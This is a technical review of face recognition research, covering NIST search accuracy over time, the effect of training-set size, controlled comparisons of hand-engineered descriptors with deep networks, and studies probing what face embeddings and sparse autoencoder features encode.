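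In 2018, Grother and colleagues repeated the earlier test exactly, searching for mugshots in a gallery of 1.6 million people. The table gives the share of searches that failed with each year's best algorithm.

| What counts as a failure | October 2013 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| Right person below a threshold that gives a false match in 0.1% of searches for absent people | 9.7% | 1.6% |

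By 2018, at least 28 developers had an algorithm more accurate than the best one from 2013. NIST told the public that the software had become 20 times better at searching a database. That figure applies to how well the software ranks candidates, which matters to a detective reviewing a list of them. At the strict threshold an unattended system would need, errors fell by a factor of six.

The threshold mattered even more in a gallery of 12 million people with one recent photograph each. The algorithm that ranked best failed to put the right person first in only 0.45% of searches. At the strict threshold, it missed 15.8%, and no algorithm missed fewer than 10.7%. Many correct matches scored below the threshold, often because the person had aged or the photograph was poor. Developers did not all benefit equally from the new methods, since error rates in a given test ranged from a few tenths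 of a percent to over 50%.

Grother and colleagues attribute the gains to deep convolutional networks, which some developers added to their older methods and others used to replace them. NIST does not look inside the software it tests, and it explains in a follow-up report that the attribution comes from discussion with developers. The attribution is plausible, because the developers had no obvious reason to mislead NIST and the timing of the sudden improvement fits. However, the two tests were five years apart, and the companies were also collecting more photographs and buying faster computers.

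Accuracy has continued to improve. NIST (2021) added a test that searches photographs from airport immigration lanes against a database of standard portraits. In January 2024, according to Biometric Update, NEC reached 99.88% in a gallery of 12 million mugshots, missing 12 people in every 10,000 searches. ID Tech Wire reports that the leading figures in these tests are miss rates at a threshold that allows false matches in 0.3% of searches. If NEC's figure uses that threshold, the closest 2018 figure is the 10.7% above. The 2018 threshold was stricter, but that is unlikely to explain an almost 90-fold difference.

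In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced that it had come first in every mugshot category, including the gallery of 12 million, and had made over 40% fewer errors on the border photographs than with its 2025 algorithm. The announcement gives no error rates, and if errors were already rare, the absolute improvement may be small. The gaps between developers are narrowing, and companies now also compete on profile views and accuracy on very large galleries (Singal, 2026, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*). A month later, TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American newcomer, rose to the top ranks (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*). In October, NIST began to require a minimum verification accuracy from new entrants to the search test (Singal, 2026, *NIST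 sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

These results come mostly from posed official photographs. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the error rate under such controlled conditions is about one in 1,000, but accuracy is much lower on surveillance images, where it is also harder to measure. Average error rates can also hide large differences between demographic groups.

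### Training-set size and IJB-C

When LFW became too easy, researchers moved to harder collections such as IJB-C, a set of still photographs and video frames from a US intelligence research programme. Kim and colleagues listed the best published IJB-C result for each of the main public training sets. The last column gives the share of genuine pairs accepted at an FMR of 0.01%.

| Training set | Photographs | People | Genuine pairs accepted |
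|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 0.5 million | 10,000 | 89.84% |
| MS1MV2 | 5.8 million | 85,000 | 95.67% |
| MS1MV3 | 5.1 million | 93,000 | 95.10% |
| WebFace4M | 4.2 million | 200,000 | 96.03% |
| Glint360K | 17 million | 360,000 | 97.20% |
| WebFace12M | 12 million | 600,000 | 97.82% |
| WebFace42M | 42 million | 2 million | 97.99% |

The rows are ordered by number of people, and accuracy rises at every step except one. Accuracy follows the number of photographs less closely. WebFace4M has fewer photographs than MS1MV2 but more than twice as many people, and it gave a slightly better result. This fits the earlier DeepID2 experiment, in which a network learned better features when it had to tell more people apart.

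The gains get smaller as the sets grow. Going from half a million photographs to 4.2 million cut the share of rejected genuine pairs from 10.2% to 4.0%, but a further tenfold increase, to 42 million, cut it only to 2.0%. Kim and colleagues fitted curves to the results and concluded that accuracy starts to level off at around 42 million photographs or 2 million people.

The best results came from five different methods, so the table does not isolate the effect of training data. A researcher with a new loss or type of network would tend to train it on the largest set available, so some of the apparent effect of data may be due to the methods. All five methods are deep networks, so the table does not measure how much a hand-engineered system would have gained from the same photographs.

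### What else changed

The LFW record has the same problem. Between 2013 and 2015, developers changed the features, training data, alignment and comparison method, often all at once.

Alignment made a large difference to FaceNet. When Schroff and colleagues cropped a fixed area from the centre of each LFW photograph, the network scored 98.87%, or 68 wrong pairs. When they first aligned the faces with a face detector, the same network got only 22 wrong. Combining networks also helped. A single DeepID2+ network given the whole face scored 98.70%, or 78 wrong pairs, while 25 networks given different parts of the face got 32 wrong when combined.

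The number of training photographs does not explain how the systems rank. DeepID2+ learned from about 290,000 photographs of 12,000 people and made a fifth as many errors as DeepFace, which learned from 4.4 million. But those photographs showed only 4,030 people, and DeepFace did not use the pairwise loss or Joint Bayesian.

The nearest thing to a fair comparison in the record is between high-dimensional LBP and DeepID2. Both systems located landmarks on the face, compressed their measurements with principal component analysis and used Joint Bayesian to compare the results. The LBP system made 290 errors and DeepID2 made 51. But DeepID2 had about 200,000 training photographs, roughly twice as many as the LBP system, of more than three times as many people. Its developers also trained 200 networks and kept the 25 most useful views of the face.

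GaussianFace used local binary patterns, more varied training data and a more flexible model, and made 89 errors on LFW, closing 84% of the gap between the other two. Most of the improvement on LFW was therefore possible without learning the features from pixels. It is unclear whether that would hold on a harder test, because the best deep networks had their largest lead in searches, and Sun and colleagues' search results do not include GaussianFace.

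## Experiments that compare the two kinds of feature under equal conditions

Some researchers have isolated the effect of the features by putting both kinds through the same steps on the same photographs. Training data is the hardest part to equalise. The LBP formula is fixed, so extra photographs can improve only the steps after it, whereas they can also improve a network's features. Most of these experiments therefore compare a formula with a network already trained on a large collection. A few remove that advantage by training the network on very few photographs.

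### Covering part of the face

Sun and colleagues compared their DeepID2+ network with a high-dimensional LBP descriptor of 99,120 numbers. They tested both on the same LFW pairs, using Joint Bayesian as the statistical comparison model. They then covered 10% to 70% of each face's area in one test, and in another placed a square block, 10 to 70 pixels wide, at a random position on the face. They had trained the networks and the comparison models only on uncovered faces.

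| Condition | LBP | One network, top layer | 25 networks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the face covered | below 70% | above 90% | 93.9% |
| Random block of 50 × 50 pixels | about 70% | 89.2% | 92.4% |

On this test, where guessing would score 50%, LBP lost accuracy sharply when random blocks covered as little as 10% to 20% of the face. The network's accuracy dropped only gradually, although the blocks usually fell in different places in the two photographs, making even two pictures of one person differ in many pixels.

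The network's accuracy fell quickly once the cover passed half of the face and reached the eyes. With only the forehead and hair showing, the 25 networks together still got 88.2% of pairs right. That is less impressive given that people shown LFW photographs with the face blacked out were right 94.27% of the time. Part of the network's tolerance of covered faces probably comes from hair, which changes between photographs more easily than bone structure.

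DeepID2+ has four convolutional layers, and Sun and colleagues attached a separate output of 512 numbers to each. They trained all four outputs on the same photographs and labels, with the same losses. The outputs from the second, third and fourth layers held up well when the face was partly hidden, but the first layer's output lost accuracy much as LBP did. Because the data was identical, this comparison separates the type of feature from the quantity of data better than any other in the study. Learning from 290,000 photographs did not make the shallow feature robust, so the robustness of the deeper ones came from depth or something that comes with it, such as the larger area of the picture that each number in a deeper layer depends on.

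The researchers also tested why DeepID2+ was better than DeepID2, its predecessor. They had made three changes:

- more filters in each layer, and 512 output numbers instead of 160
- 290,000 training photographs of 12,000 people instead of 160,000 photographs of 8,000
- a loss attached to every convolutional layer instead of only at the end

With all the changes, the best single network's accuracy on LFW pairs with uncovered faces rose from 96.72% to 98.70%. Three more networks, each trained without one of these changes, all did worse than the full version, so more data was only one cause of the improvement.

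A further test removed Joint Bayesian, reduced each of the network's outputs to active or inactive, and compared two faces by counting the outputs that differed. A single network still got 96.45% of pairs right, making 213 errors in 6,000. High-dimensional LBP had made 290 errors with a fitted comparison model. The network's outputs already excluded most of the variation that Joint Bayesian has to remove from LBP templates.

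### Single units and single LBP counts

Sun and colleagues next tested single entries of a template. For people in LFW whom the network had never seen, they searched for the one output, or unit, that best separated each person's photographs from everyone else's. They did the same for attributes such as "male". The scoring gave equal weight to photographs with and without the attribute, so guessing would again score 50%. The best units reached about 97% for some people and some attributes, while most single LBP counts stayed close to 50%.

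A researcher can label some DeepID2+ units "bald" or "senior" and be right most of the time, but can't do the same with LBP entries, even though every LBP entry has an exact definition and no DeepID2+ unit does. The network's training labels contained only identities, not these attributes.

The units were selective for "male", "white", "Black", "Asian", "child", "senior", "bald" and "gray hair". They were much less selective for "youth", "middle aged" and black, blond or brown hair. Sun and colleagues point out that the same person may appear in photographs at different ages and with different hair colours. Training on identity weakens responses to traits that change in this way.

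A label attached in this way is weaker than a definition. The typical unit was active for about half of all photographs, so calling a unit "the Bush unit" because it is always active for George W. Bush would be misleading, since it is also active for many other people. The researchers also picked the best unit for each attribute, and many other units were poor at distinguishing attributes. A unit that separates men from women with few errors may be responding to beards, eyebrows, jaws or a mixture, just as the "round jaw" classifier of 2009 might have depended on something other than the jaw. Single units of DeepID2+ were easier to name than single LBP counts, but no unit could be traced to a place on the face.

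### Caricatures

The LFW photographs resembled those that DeepID2+ had learned from. Huo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *WebCaricature*, used caricatures, which would be new to a network trained on photographs. They collected 6,042 caricatures and 5,974 photographs of 252 celebrities and tested whether software could tell if a caricature and a photograph showed the same person.

The researchers tested four kinds of feature in the same way. The software rotated and scaled each picture to bring the eyes to fixed positions, computed the features, and compressed them with principal component analysis. Three of the features were hand-engineered: LBP, Gabor filters and SIFT, which records the directions of edges around a point. The fourth came from VGG-Face, a network trained on 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people and not retrained on drawings. The table shows the share of genuine pairs accepted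 with each feature at two false match rates.

| Feature | Accepted at an FMR of 0.1% | Accepted at an FMR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| LBP | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Gabor | 3.2% | 9.8% |
| SIFT | 2.8% | 10.5% |
| VGG-Face | 21.4% | 40.3% |

LBP was hardly better than guessing, which would accept 1% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 1%. This is probably because LBP counts fine textures, and ink or paint has a different texture from skin. VGG-Face also missed most of the genuine pairs, but it did far better than the others. It had not been trained on this kind of picture, so its advantage did not come only from having seen similar ones.

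All four features used the same alignment, but it suited some better than others. Caricaturists stretch chins and noses, so a crop based on the eyes can cut off part of the face. VGG-Face did better with a box around the whole face, and SIFT did better with small patches around 17 landmarks that people had marked by hand on the drawings. Huo and colleagues also tried comparison methods fitted to the differences between drawings and photographs. With the best combination for each, SIFT accepted 11.7% of genuine pairs and VGG-Face 39.1% at an FMR of 0.1%.

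Under the shared procedure, VGG-Face accepted almost eight times as many genuine pairs as SIFT. With the best alignment and comparison for each, it accepted a little over three times as many. The fitted comparison helped SIFT more than VGG-Face, as it had helped LBP in GaussianFace. Hand-engineered features depend more on the steps that follow them, so a test that holds every other step constant can overstate their weakness. The remaining gap reflects both the network's design and the 2.6 million photographs used to train it.

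### Conditions missing from the training photographs

Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel (2016), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Learning Based Representation for Face Recognition*, looked for conditions that make such a network fail. For the tests in the table below, they gave VGG-Face ordinary frontal pictures of each person, seven for the two lighting tests and one for the others. They then tested whether it could identify the same people in pictures that differed in one respect at a time.

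| Change in the picture | People identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Scarf over the lower face | 86% |
| Sunglasses | 34% |
| Head turned 67.5 degrees | 88% to 92% |
| Full profile | 41% to 44% |
| Light 60 to 77 degrees off to the side or above | 47% |
| Light more than 77 degrees off | 14% |

The difference between scarves and sunglasses is consistent with the DeepID2+ experiment, in which accuracy stayed high until the covering reached the eyes. Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel attribute the failures under strong side lighting to the training photographs, which were mostly well-lit and showed celebrities from the web.

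They then evened out the lighting in the hardest pictures with a processing step that other researchers had designed by hand. Accuracy rose from 47% to 72% for the first of the two lighting groups and from 14% to 74% for the second. In this hybrid system, the hand-designed step came before the learned one and supplied a rule about light that the training photographs had not.

*Investigating Nuisance Factors* (2017) concluded instead that deep networks do not benefit from steps that normalise their input. That study used everyday photographs and varied the position, size and alignment of the face. Training on web photographs already exposes networks to plenty of such variation, so a designed step may have had little left to correct. The laboratory lamps, by contrast, produced shadows that rarely occur in pictures of celebrities.

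The two researchers also tested misalignment by adding random errors to the eye positions before cropping the face. VGG-Face tolerated errors of up to 10% of the distance between the eyes. Older methods that compare faces pixel by pixel are known to be sensitive to misalignment.

However, the study did not test a hand-engineered system on the same pictures. It compares VGG-Face with published results, in which methods built for a particular problem, such as sunglasses or uneven light, did better. Those results show what a specialised design could achieve, but not how a single hand-engineered descriptor would perform under all the conditions in the table.

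The experiment also shows that networks with similar LFW scores can perform very differently on other pictures. A smaller network, Lightened CNN, had scored 98.13% on LFW, less than one percentage point below VGG-Face. On another set of laboratory pictures with changing light, VGG-Face identified 93% of the faces and Lightened CNN 21%. Some of that gap may come from the set-up, since the researchers subtracted the average picture of VGG-Face's training set from every picture.

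Random noise is another weakness of deep networks. When Karahan, Kilinc and colleagues (2016) added increasing amounts of it to test pictures, VGG-Face's accuracy fell from 79% with no noise to 43% at noise level 30 and 22% at level 50. They did not set out to compare networks with hand-engineered features, so the result doesn't show which kind handles noise better.

### Training networks on little data

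In *Learning Face Representation from Scratch*, Yi, Lei and colleagues (2014) wrote that in face recognition at the time "data is more important than algorithm". The best networks had been trained on private collections, so Yi and colleagues published CASIA-WebFace, a collection of 500,000 photographs, to let other researchers compete. A direct way to test their claim is to train networks without a large collection.

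Hu, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *When Face Recognition Meets with Deep Learning*, compared the two kinds of feature under equal conditions by training networks only on LFW's own training portion, which has roughly 10,000 photographs of about 4,000 people, fewer than three each on average. They tried three sizes of small network, because large networks tend to memorise a small collection. They compared their best system with published results obtained under the same LFW rules, which allow outside photographs only if nobody has labelled the people in them.

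| System | Correct pairs on LFW |
|---|---|
| One network | 78.8% |
| 16 networks, each given a different part of the face | 83.3% |
| The same 16 networks with Joint Bayesian | 87.6% |
| Fisher vectors, a long hand-engineered descriptor with a learned projection | 93.0% |
| High-dimensional LBP | 93.2% |

With about 10,000 photographs to learn from, the best network system got 742 pairs wrong, while high-dimensional LBP, a hand-engineered descriptor, got 409 wrong. This is the strongest evidence that the networks' lead depended on data, because both sides learned from the same labelled photographs under the rules. Their inputs still differed, since the networks worked from crops of 58 × 58 pixels and the LBP descriptor took its measurements around landmarks at several magnifications.

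A year later, Hu and a partly different group found a way to get more out of the same small collection. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Frankenstein*, divided each face into five parts: the two eyes, the nose, the mouth and everything else. Their software pasted one or more parts from one person's photograph into another's and labelled the result as a new person. Five parts can come from two people in 2⁵ − 2 = 30 mixed ways, so S real people yield

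30 × S(S − 1) / 2

invented ones. For 4,000 people that is about 240 million. The researchers turned 10,000 photographs into a training set of 1.5 million, and accuracy on LFW rose from 78.97% to 95.77%. That put the networks ahead of high-dimensional LBP under the same rules, and level with networks trained on 500,000 real photographs.

Many of the composites looked wrong, with hard edges around the pasted parts or a mouth lit from a different side than the rest of the face. The mismatched lighting was useful because, if the same invented person appears with a mouth lit from the left in one picture and from the right in another, the loss penalises any response to the light on the mouth. The composites added no new photographs, but their designers used them to build into the training set the ideas that identity lies in the parts of a face and their arrangement, and that light does not change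 whose mouth it is. Engineers had once written ideas like these into the formula of a descriptor.

*Frankenstein* also explains why hand-engineered descriptors had become hard to improve. Training adjusts a network's features in response to its errors, but when a test shows that a designed feature is sensitive to pose, someone has to think of a better formula.

They worked with so little data mainly with infrared photography in mind, since nobody can download millions of labelled infrared faces from the web. On a test that matched near-infrared pictures to ordinary photographs, the composites raised the share of people whose correct match the network ranked first from 17% to 85%.

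*Evaluation of Face Recognition Algorithms Under Noise*, a master's thesis by Almatarneh (2019), made the smallest comparison, testing eight methods on 400 laboratory pictures of 40 people. The best of the older methods used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. The scores below are for pictures without noise and for pictures with some pixels replaced by random black and white specks.

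| Training pictures per person | DCT, clean | Network, clean | DCT, specks | Network, specks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75.25% | 59% | 70.25% | 45.5% |
| Five | 95.25% | 99.5% | 95% | 95.25% |

DCT was well ahead with one training picture per person, but with five the network was more accurate on clean pictures. Noise reduced the network's accuracy more than DCT's in both cases. The DCT scores are all multiples of 0.25%, which would fit a test on all 400 pictures, including the training pictures, although according to the thesis the test pictures were different ones. If the training pictures were included and DCT recognised all of them, its accuracy on new pictures with one training picture per person was 72.5%, still ahead of the network.

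Face recognition systems often have only one picture of each enrolled person, but that does not require training a network on 40 pictures. Developers normally train the network on other people, then use it to compute a template from each enrolled person's picture. VGG-Face worked this way in the pose tests, and with a single frontal picture of each person it identified about 98% of faces turned 22.5 degrees. Hand-engineered features have a real advantage when there is no large collection of the right kind of picture to train on, but a small gallery alone does not give them one.

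### Phones, body cameras and recent small tests

Researchers have also claimed that hand-engineered descriptors need less computation. Almadan and Rattani (2021), in *Towards On-Device Face Recognition in Body-worn Cameras*, compared six of them with networks on video frames of 132 students, taken by a camera on a researcher's chest. Many of the frames were blurred. The researchers trained their networks on the 5.8 million photographs in MS1MV2 and compared templates by a simple distance or cosine. The table covers two of the hand-engineered descriptors, LBP and the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which counts edge directions in each part of a picture. It also covers LightCNN-29, a network small enough for phones, and ResNet-50, a larger one.

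| System | Same office light, right person first | Enrolled in office light, searched in daylight, right person first | Same search, right person in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBP | 60.1% | 16.7% | 62.2% |
| HOG | 65.9% | 20.6% | 64.0% |
| LightCNN-29 | 94.5% | 22.9% | 47.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.3% | 94.5% | 99.6% |

In constant light, the small network far outperformed the descriptors. When the light changed, it was hardly better than HOG at ranking the right person first and worse at getting that person into the top ten. HOG would therefore have been more useful than that network to an officer reading a list of ten candidates, though ResNet-50 was much better than either.

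Size does not explain ResNet-50's lead, because VGG-16 has almost six times as many weights and also put the right person first in only 27% of the daylight searches. Training may explain more of it. Almadan and Rattani took the ResNet-50 results from their own earlier study and trained the other networks with a plain classification loss, without the margin that ArcFace adds. The experiment shows that a network trained on millions of photographs can still fail to recognize faces after a change from office light to daylight.

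Timings on phones also weaken the argument that hand-engineered features are needed for speed. On an iPhone XR, ResNet-50 took 834 milliseconds to compute a template, and LightCNN-9, a smaller relative of LightCNN-29, took 171. On the much older iPhone 6, LightCNN-9 took 562 milliseconds. A delay of a fifth of a second is short enough for many uses, so few devices as capable as a phone would need a hand-engineered descriptor just to save time.

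A well-designed descriptor can beat a network on some collections. *Local Directional Relation Pattern for Unconstrained and Robust Face Retrieval* (Dubey, 2017) extended LBP by comparing pixels with one another at several distances along eight directions, producing a template of 1,024 numbers. The descriptor beat networks trained on everyday objects on most face collections, but this is a weak test because those networks had not been trained to tell people apart. The network in dlib, a widely used free software library, was trained on faces and is a more relevant comparison. Dubey's descriptor retrieved more pictures of the right person than dlib did on three older collections, two of them mostly frontal faces, but dlib did much better on LFW.

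Dubey concludes that the descriptor depends less on training data and is therefore more general. But on LFW, the collection closest to everyday use, only 41% of the top five pictures the descriptor returned showed the right person, compared with 96% on a laboratory collection of 40 people. All the pictures were only 64 × 64 pixels, which may have suited a texture count better than a network built for larger crops.

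A more recent test shows the same dependence on easy conditions. *Intelligent Face Recognition* (Jarullah, Mohammad and colleagues, 2025) compared ten kinds of feature on webcam pictures of 50 people. With a support vector machine as the classifier, HOG identified 99.5% of test pictures correctly, VGG-16 99.8% and LBP 68.1%. The software only had to choose among 50 people it had been trained on. The researchers also expanded 5,586 pictures to 29,086 by flipping, blurring and otherwise altering them, and they describe doing this before they describe splitting the set at random. If they did split it after the alterations, altered copies of one picture could be in both the training and test sets, and the classifier would mostly have to recognise pictures very similar to ones it had been trained on. Face embeddings, which are made for telling people apart, identified only 46.3% correctly on the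 same task, which is another reason to doubt that the test measured the ability to recognise people in new photographs.

*An Empirical Study of Handcrafted Feature Learning and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) compared the two kinds of feature on recognizing facial expressions, not identity. On posed laboratory pictures with exaggerated expressions, HOG with a support vector machine reached 98.4% and a convolutional network reached 96.9%. On two harder collections the network led, with 51.6% to 44.0% on one and 72.4% to 58.2% on the other.

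## What has been found inside learned face embeddings

Researchers usually find out what information an embedding holds by probing. They compute embeddings for photographs whose attributes they know, then train a simple classifier to predict those attributes from the embeddings alone. If the classifier succeeds with people who were not in its training data, the embeddings contain the information in some form.

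### Attributes that a classifier can read

Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (*Beyond Identity*, 2020) ran a broad test of this kind, with 113 attributes. They trained a small neural network on embeddings from FaceNet, which have 128 numbers each, and from ArcFace, which have 512. Forty of the attributes came from CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, and the other 73 came from LFW. Some, such as "male", appear in both lists and count twice.

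The table gives some of the CelebA results for people who were not in the training photographs. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faces with and without the attribute, so guessing would score 50%.

| Attribute | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Bald | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| Wearing a hat | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Smiling | 80.1% | 71.7% |
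| Big nose | 77.4% | 75.8% |
| Narrow eyes | 66.5% | 60.7% |
| Oval face | 63.4% | 61.9% |

Terhörst and colleagues called an attribute easily predictable if the classifier scored above 90% across all the photographs, and predictable if it did so only on the half it was most confident about. A high score with either of the two networks was enough. They counted 39 easily predictable attributes, 35 predictable ones and 39 that the classifier could hardly predict. Hair, beards and accessories were mostly easily predictable, noses and face shape mostly predictable, and mouths and skin mostly hard to predict. This surprised them, because a face recognition system is supposed to ignore hats and rely on features such as noses.

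The labels probably explain part of the pattern, because people disagree more about what counts as an oval face than about whether someone wears glasses. The 2009 trait classifiers of Kumar and colleagues worked directly from photographs and got "oval face" right only 70% of the time. A score of 63% from an embedding therefore does not show that the network discarded the shape of the face.

Terhörst and colleagues also note that a probe can fail because its classifier is too simple to find the pattern or has too few examples. This probably happened in their own tests, where the ArcFace embeddings gave 98.4% for "male" on CelebA but only 83.9% on LFW, a much smaller collection. The LFW labels were also less reliable because they were another classifier's scores. The researchers checked samples by eye and threw out about half of the labels, which left some attributes with very few examples,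 including "round face" with only nine training photographs.

Successful probes can mislead too. Nearly all the people wearing lipstick in CelebA are women, so a classifier that can tell women from men will do fairly well on "wearing lipstick" even if the embedding contains no information about lips. Terhörst and colleagues similarly attribute the high score for "attractive woman" to its correlation with make-up and jewellery.

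### Single units and directions

A group at the University of Texas at Dallas that includes Alice O'Toole studied how this information is arranged. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (2018), Hill, Parde and colleagues rendered laser scans of 70 men's and 70 women's heads from five viewpoints under two kinds of light. This gave 1,400 pictures that differed only in known ways. The network they tested had learned from 5.7 million ordinary photographs and produced 512 numbers per picture.

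On a map that placed similar embeddings close together, men and women occupied roughly separate halves, and each person formed a cluster. Within a cluster, the pictures split by lighting, and under each light they lay in order from the frontal view to the side view. Simple classifiers identified the lighting correctly for 95% of the pictures and the gender for 98%, and estimated the angle of the head with an average error of 6.3 degrees. The embeddings still contained information about lighting, even though the network had learned to recognise people under any light.

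Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, then examined individual units, the 512 numbers that make up an embedding. They computed embeddings for about 22,000 everyday photographs of 3,531 people and kept only a few randomly chosen units. They measured how often a random same-person pair would score as more similar than a random different-person pair, which would be 50% by guessing. The figure was almost 100% with all 512 units, 95% with 16, 80% with four and 72% with two. It made little difference which units they kept. Sixteen units would still be far too few for a search, since one different-person pair in 20 would outscore the genuine pair.

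| | Identity | Gender | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical unit's variation explained | 69.1% | 0.45% | 0.20% |
| Units that respond to it measurably | all | 71.5% | 54.7% |
| Result with all 512 units | almost perfect separation | 91.1% correct | average error of 7.35 degrees |

The first row somewhat overstates the gap. With 3,531 people and about six photographs of each, identity would explain about 16% of the variation even in a unit that produced random numbers, while gender, with two categories, would explain almost none. But 69.1% is far above 16%, so each unit carries a good deal of information about identity.

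Parde and colleagues found that each unit in the embeddings mixed information about identity, gender and viewpoint. To tell these apart, they applied principal component analysis, which replaces the 512 units with 512 new directions, each a weighted mix of all the units. Identity lay mostly along the first 150 or so directions, gender mostly along those from about 150 to 200, and viewpoint beyond 200. They concluded that the meaning lies in directions rather than in individual units, as one would expect if rotating the embeddings leaves every match score unchanged.

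Other researchers give single units a larger role. In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) found a subset of units that were selective for particular people and also helped to tell new faces apart. Manipulating the network showed that these units mattered for recognition. The two findings can be reconciled. Parde and colleagues point out that anyone who recorded from their units one at a time, as neuroscientists record from neurons, would think many were tuned to particular people, even though every unit helped to tell everyone apart. The type of network also matters, since the units of DeepID2+, some of which were easy to label, are not arbitrary axes.

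### Readable information and the match score

A probe can read an attribute perfectly even if the attribute hardly affects any match. Suppose an embedding of length one devotes 98% of its squared length to identity and 2% to a single number for the lighting, positive for light from the left and negative for light from the right. Two photographs of one person under the same light score

0.98 + 0.02 = 1.00

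and under opposite lights they score

0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96

A probe can get the lighting right every time from the sign of one number, even though the lighting will almost never change a match decision if the threshold is 0.3. Similarly, in the network Parde and colleagues studied, viewpoint explained about 0.2% of a typical unit's variation but could still be predicted to within a few degrees.

Training reduces the information that face embeddings contain about age, sex and the sideways turn of the head, but does not remove it. Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, used a second neural network to estimate how much of this information the embeddings of two face recognition networks held. The final layer had the most information about age and the least about head turn, and all three estimates fell as training went on.

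A face recognition system decides whether two photographs match by comparing the distance between their embeddings with a threshold, so these distances are more direct evidence about its decisions than probes are. In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) studied the distances in five networks, including FaceNet and two versions of ArcFace, using photographs of 1,965 people from CelebA. For each of 40 attributes, such as "male", they took one photograph per person and compared the distances between people who shared the attribute with the distances between people who did not. The two sets of distances would look alike if the attribute had no influence, but they differed for most attributes. No attribute split the faces into separate clusters as identity does.

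Leroy and colleagues also measured how much each attribute varies among photographs of one person. If someone has the attribute in a share *p* of their photographs, its entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A person who smiles in half of their pictures has an entropy of 1 for "smiling", and a man always labeled "male" has an entropy of 0 for that attribute. Attributes with lower average entropy tended to have more influence on distances between people. The rank correlation between entropy and influence was between −0.57 and −0.66 in all five networks, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering.

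This makes the results of Terhörst and colleagues less surprising. Baldness, beards and hair colour tend to stay the same across a celebrity's photographs, so keeping them can help a network that learns from identity labels. That explanation doesn't work as well for hats and glasses, which people put on and take off. The correlation also doesn't show that the network uses baldness itself, since bald people differ from others in age and sex too.

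To study how embeddings respond to variation within one person, Leroy and colleagues used a face generator whose controls change age, pose, hair colour, expression or lighting. They changed one attribute slightly and compared the direction in which the embedding moved with the directions for similar pictures of the same person. The directions agree if the network responds to the attribute consistently, and should be unrelated if it has learned to ignore it. The networks responded most consistently to head angle and age, and least to contrast and lighting. When the researchers trained a network further on generated images in which each person varied in only one attribute, the directions for that attribute became less consistent, as expected. However, the measure doesn't account for how far the embedding moves, so a consistent response may still be too small to affect a match.

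### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a template

If meaning lies in directions, researchers need a way to find the useful ones without knowing in advance what to look for. There may be more of them than the template has numbers. Suppose a template had only two numbers, and a network used three directions, 120 degrees apart, for three features:

beard = (1, 0)

hat = (−0.5, 0.87)

glasses = (−0.5, −0.87)

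A face with a beard of strength 0.8 and a hat of strength 0.6 gets the template (0.5, 0.52). Neither number stands for the beard or the hat. The template alone doesn't determine the features, because the directions for beard, hat and glasses add up to zero. A beard of 0.9, a hat of 0.7 and glasses of 0.1 give the same template. If most faces have only a few of the possible features, the explanation without glasses is the better guess.

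A sparse autoencoder applies this idea to real templates. It first multiplies the template by a table of weights, with one row for each feature, and sets most of the results to zero. The remaining numbers are the strengths z of the active features. It then rebuilds the template by adding up the direction d that belongs to each one:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where b is the same for every face. Training adjusts the weights and directions so that x̂ is close to the original x for millions of templates while few features are active. No attribute labels are involved, so someone has to look at the features afterwards to see what they respond to.

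Sparse autoencoders differ in how they keep the number of active features low. The original version penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which also makes the remaining ones too small. The TopK version keeps only the *k* largest. JumpReLU removes everything below a learned threshold, and the gated version decides whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. Researchers developed these variants to study language models. *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) was an early attempt to use them on faces.

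### Naming the features by hand

Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2025), in *FaceMINT*, trained all four types on templates from two networks and published the software. The networks were AdaFace, which is convolutional, and SwinFace, which is a transformer, a newer design that learns which parts of the picture to combine. Each autoencoder had 65,536 features and rebuilt the 512-number templates almost perfectly. In seven of the eight autoencoders, between 200 and 445 features were active for a typical face. In the eighth, 941 were active, so its description of a face was longer than the template and not sparse by comparison.

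The researchers sampled 200 features from each autoencoder. They chose features that were active for between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 photographs, and left out those that responded to only one person. For each feature, two examiners looked at up to 256 of the photographs that activated it most strongly and accepted a name if they agreed on it. The names include "infants", "baseball caps", "older men, beards" and "squinting". Rot and colleagues acknowledge that relatively few features had an obvious meaning, though they had found none among the original 512 numbers.

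They then showed the photographs for some of these features to 89 people, mostly not experts, and asked what the pictures had in common.

| Name given by the examiners | People who described the same thing |
|---|---|
| Caricatures, comics | 99% |
| Infants | 98% |
| Bindi (a forehead mark) | 89% |
| Overweight | 60% |
| Squinting | 25% |
| Red cheeks | 19% |
| Large forehead | 17% |

People agreed about objects and obvious categories, but much less about the shape of the forehead or the look of the eyes, which would matter more to examiners comparing faces. Even the agreed names may be incomplete, because some features may partly recognise individuals with many photographs in the collection. Of the 256 photographs that most strongly activated the "bindi" feature, 92 showed one person, and 77 of the top 256 for "older men, beards" showed another.

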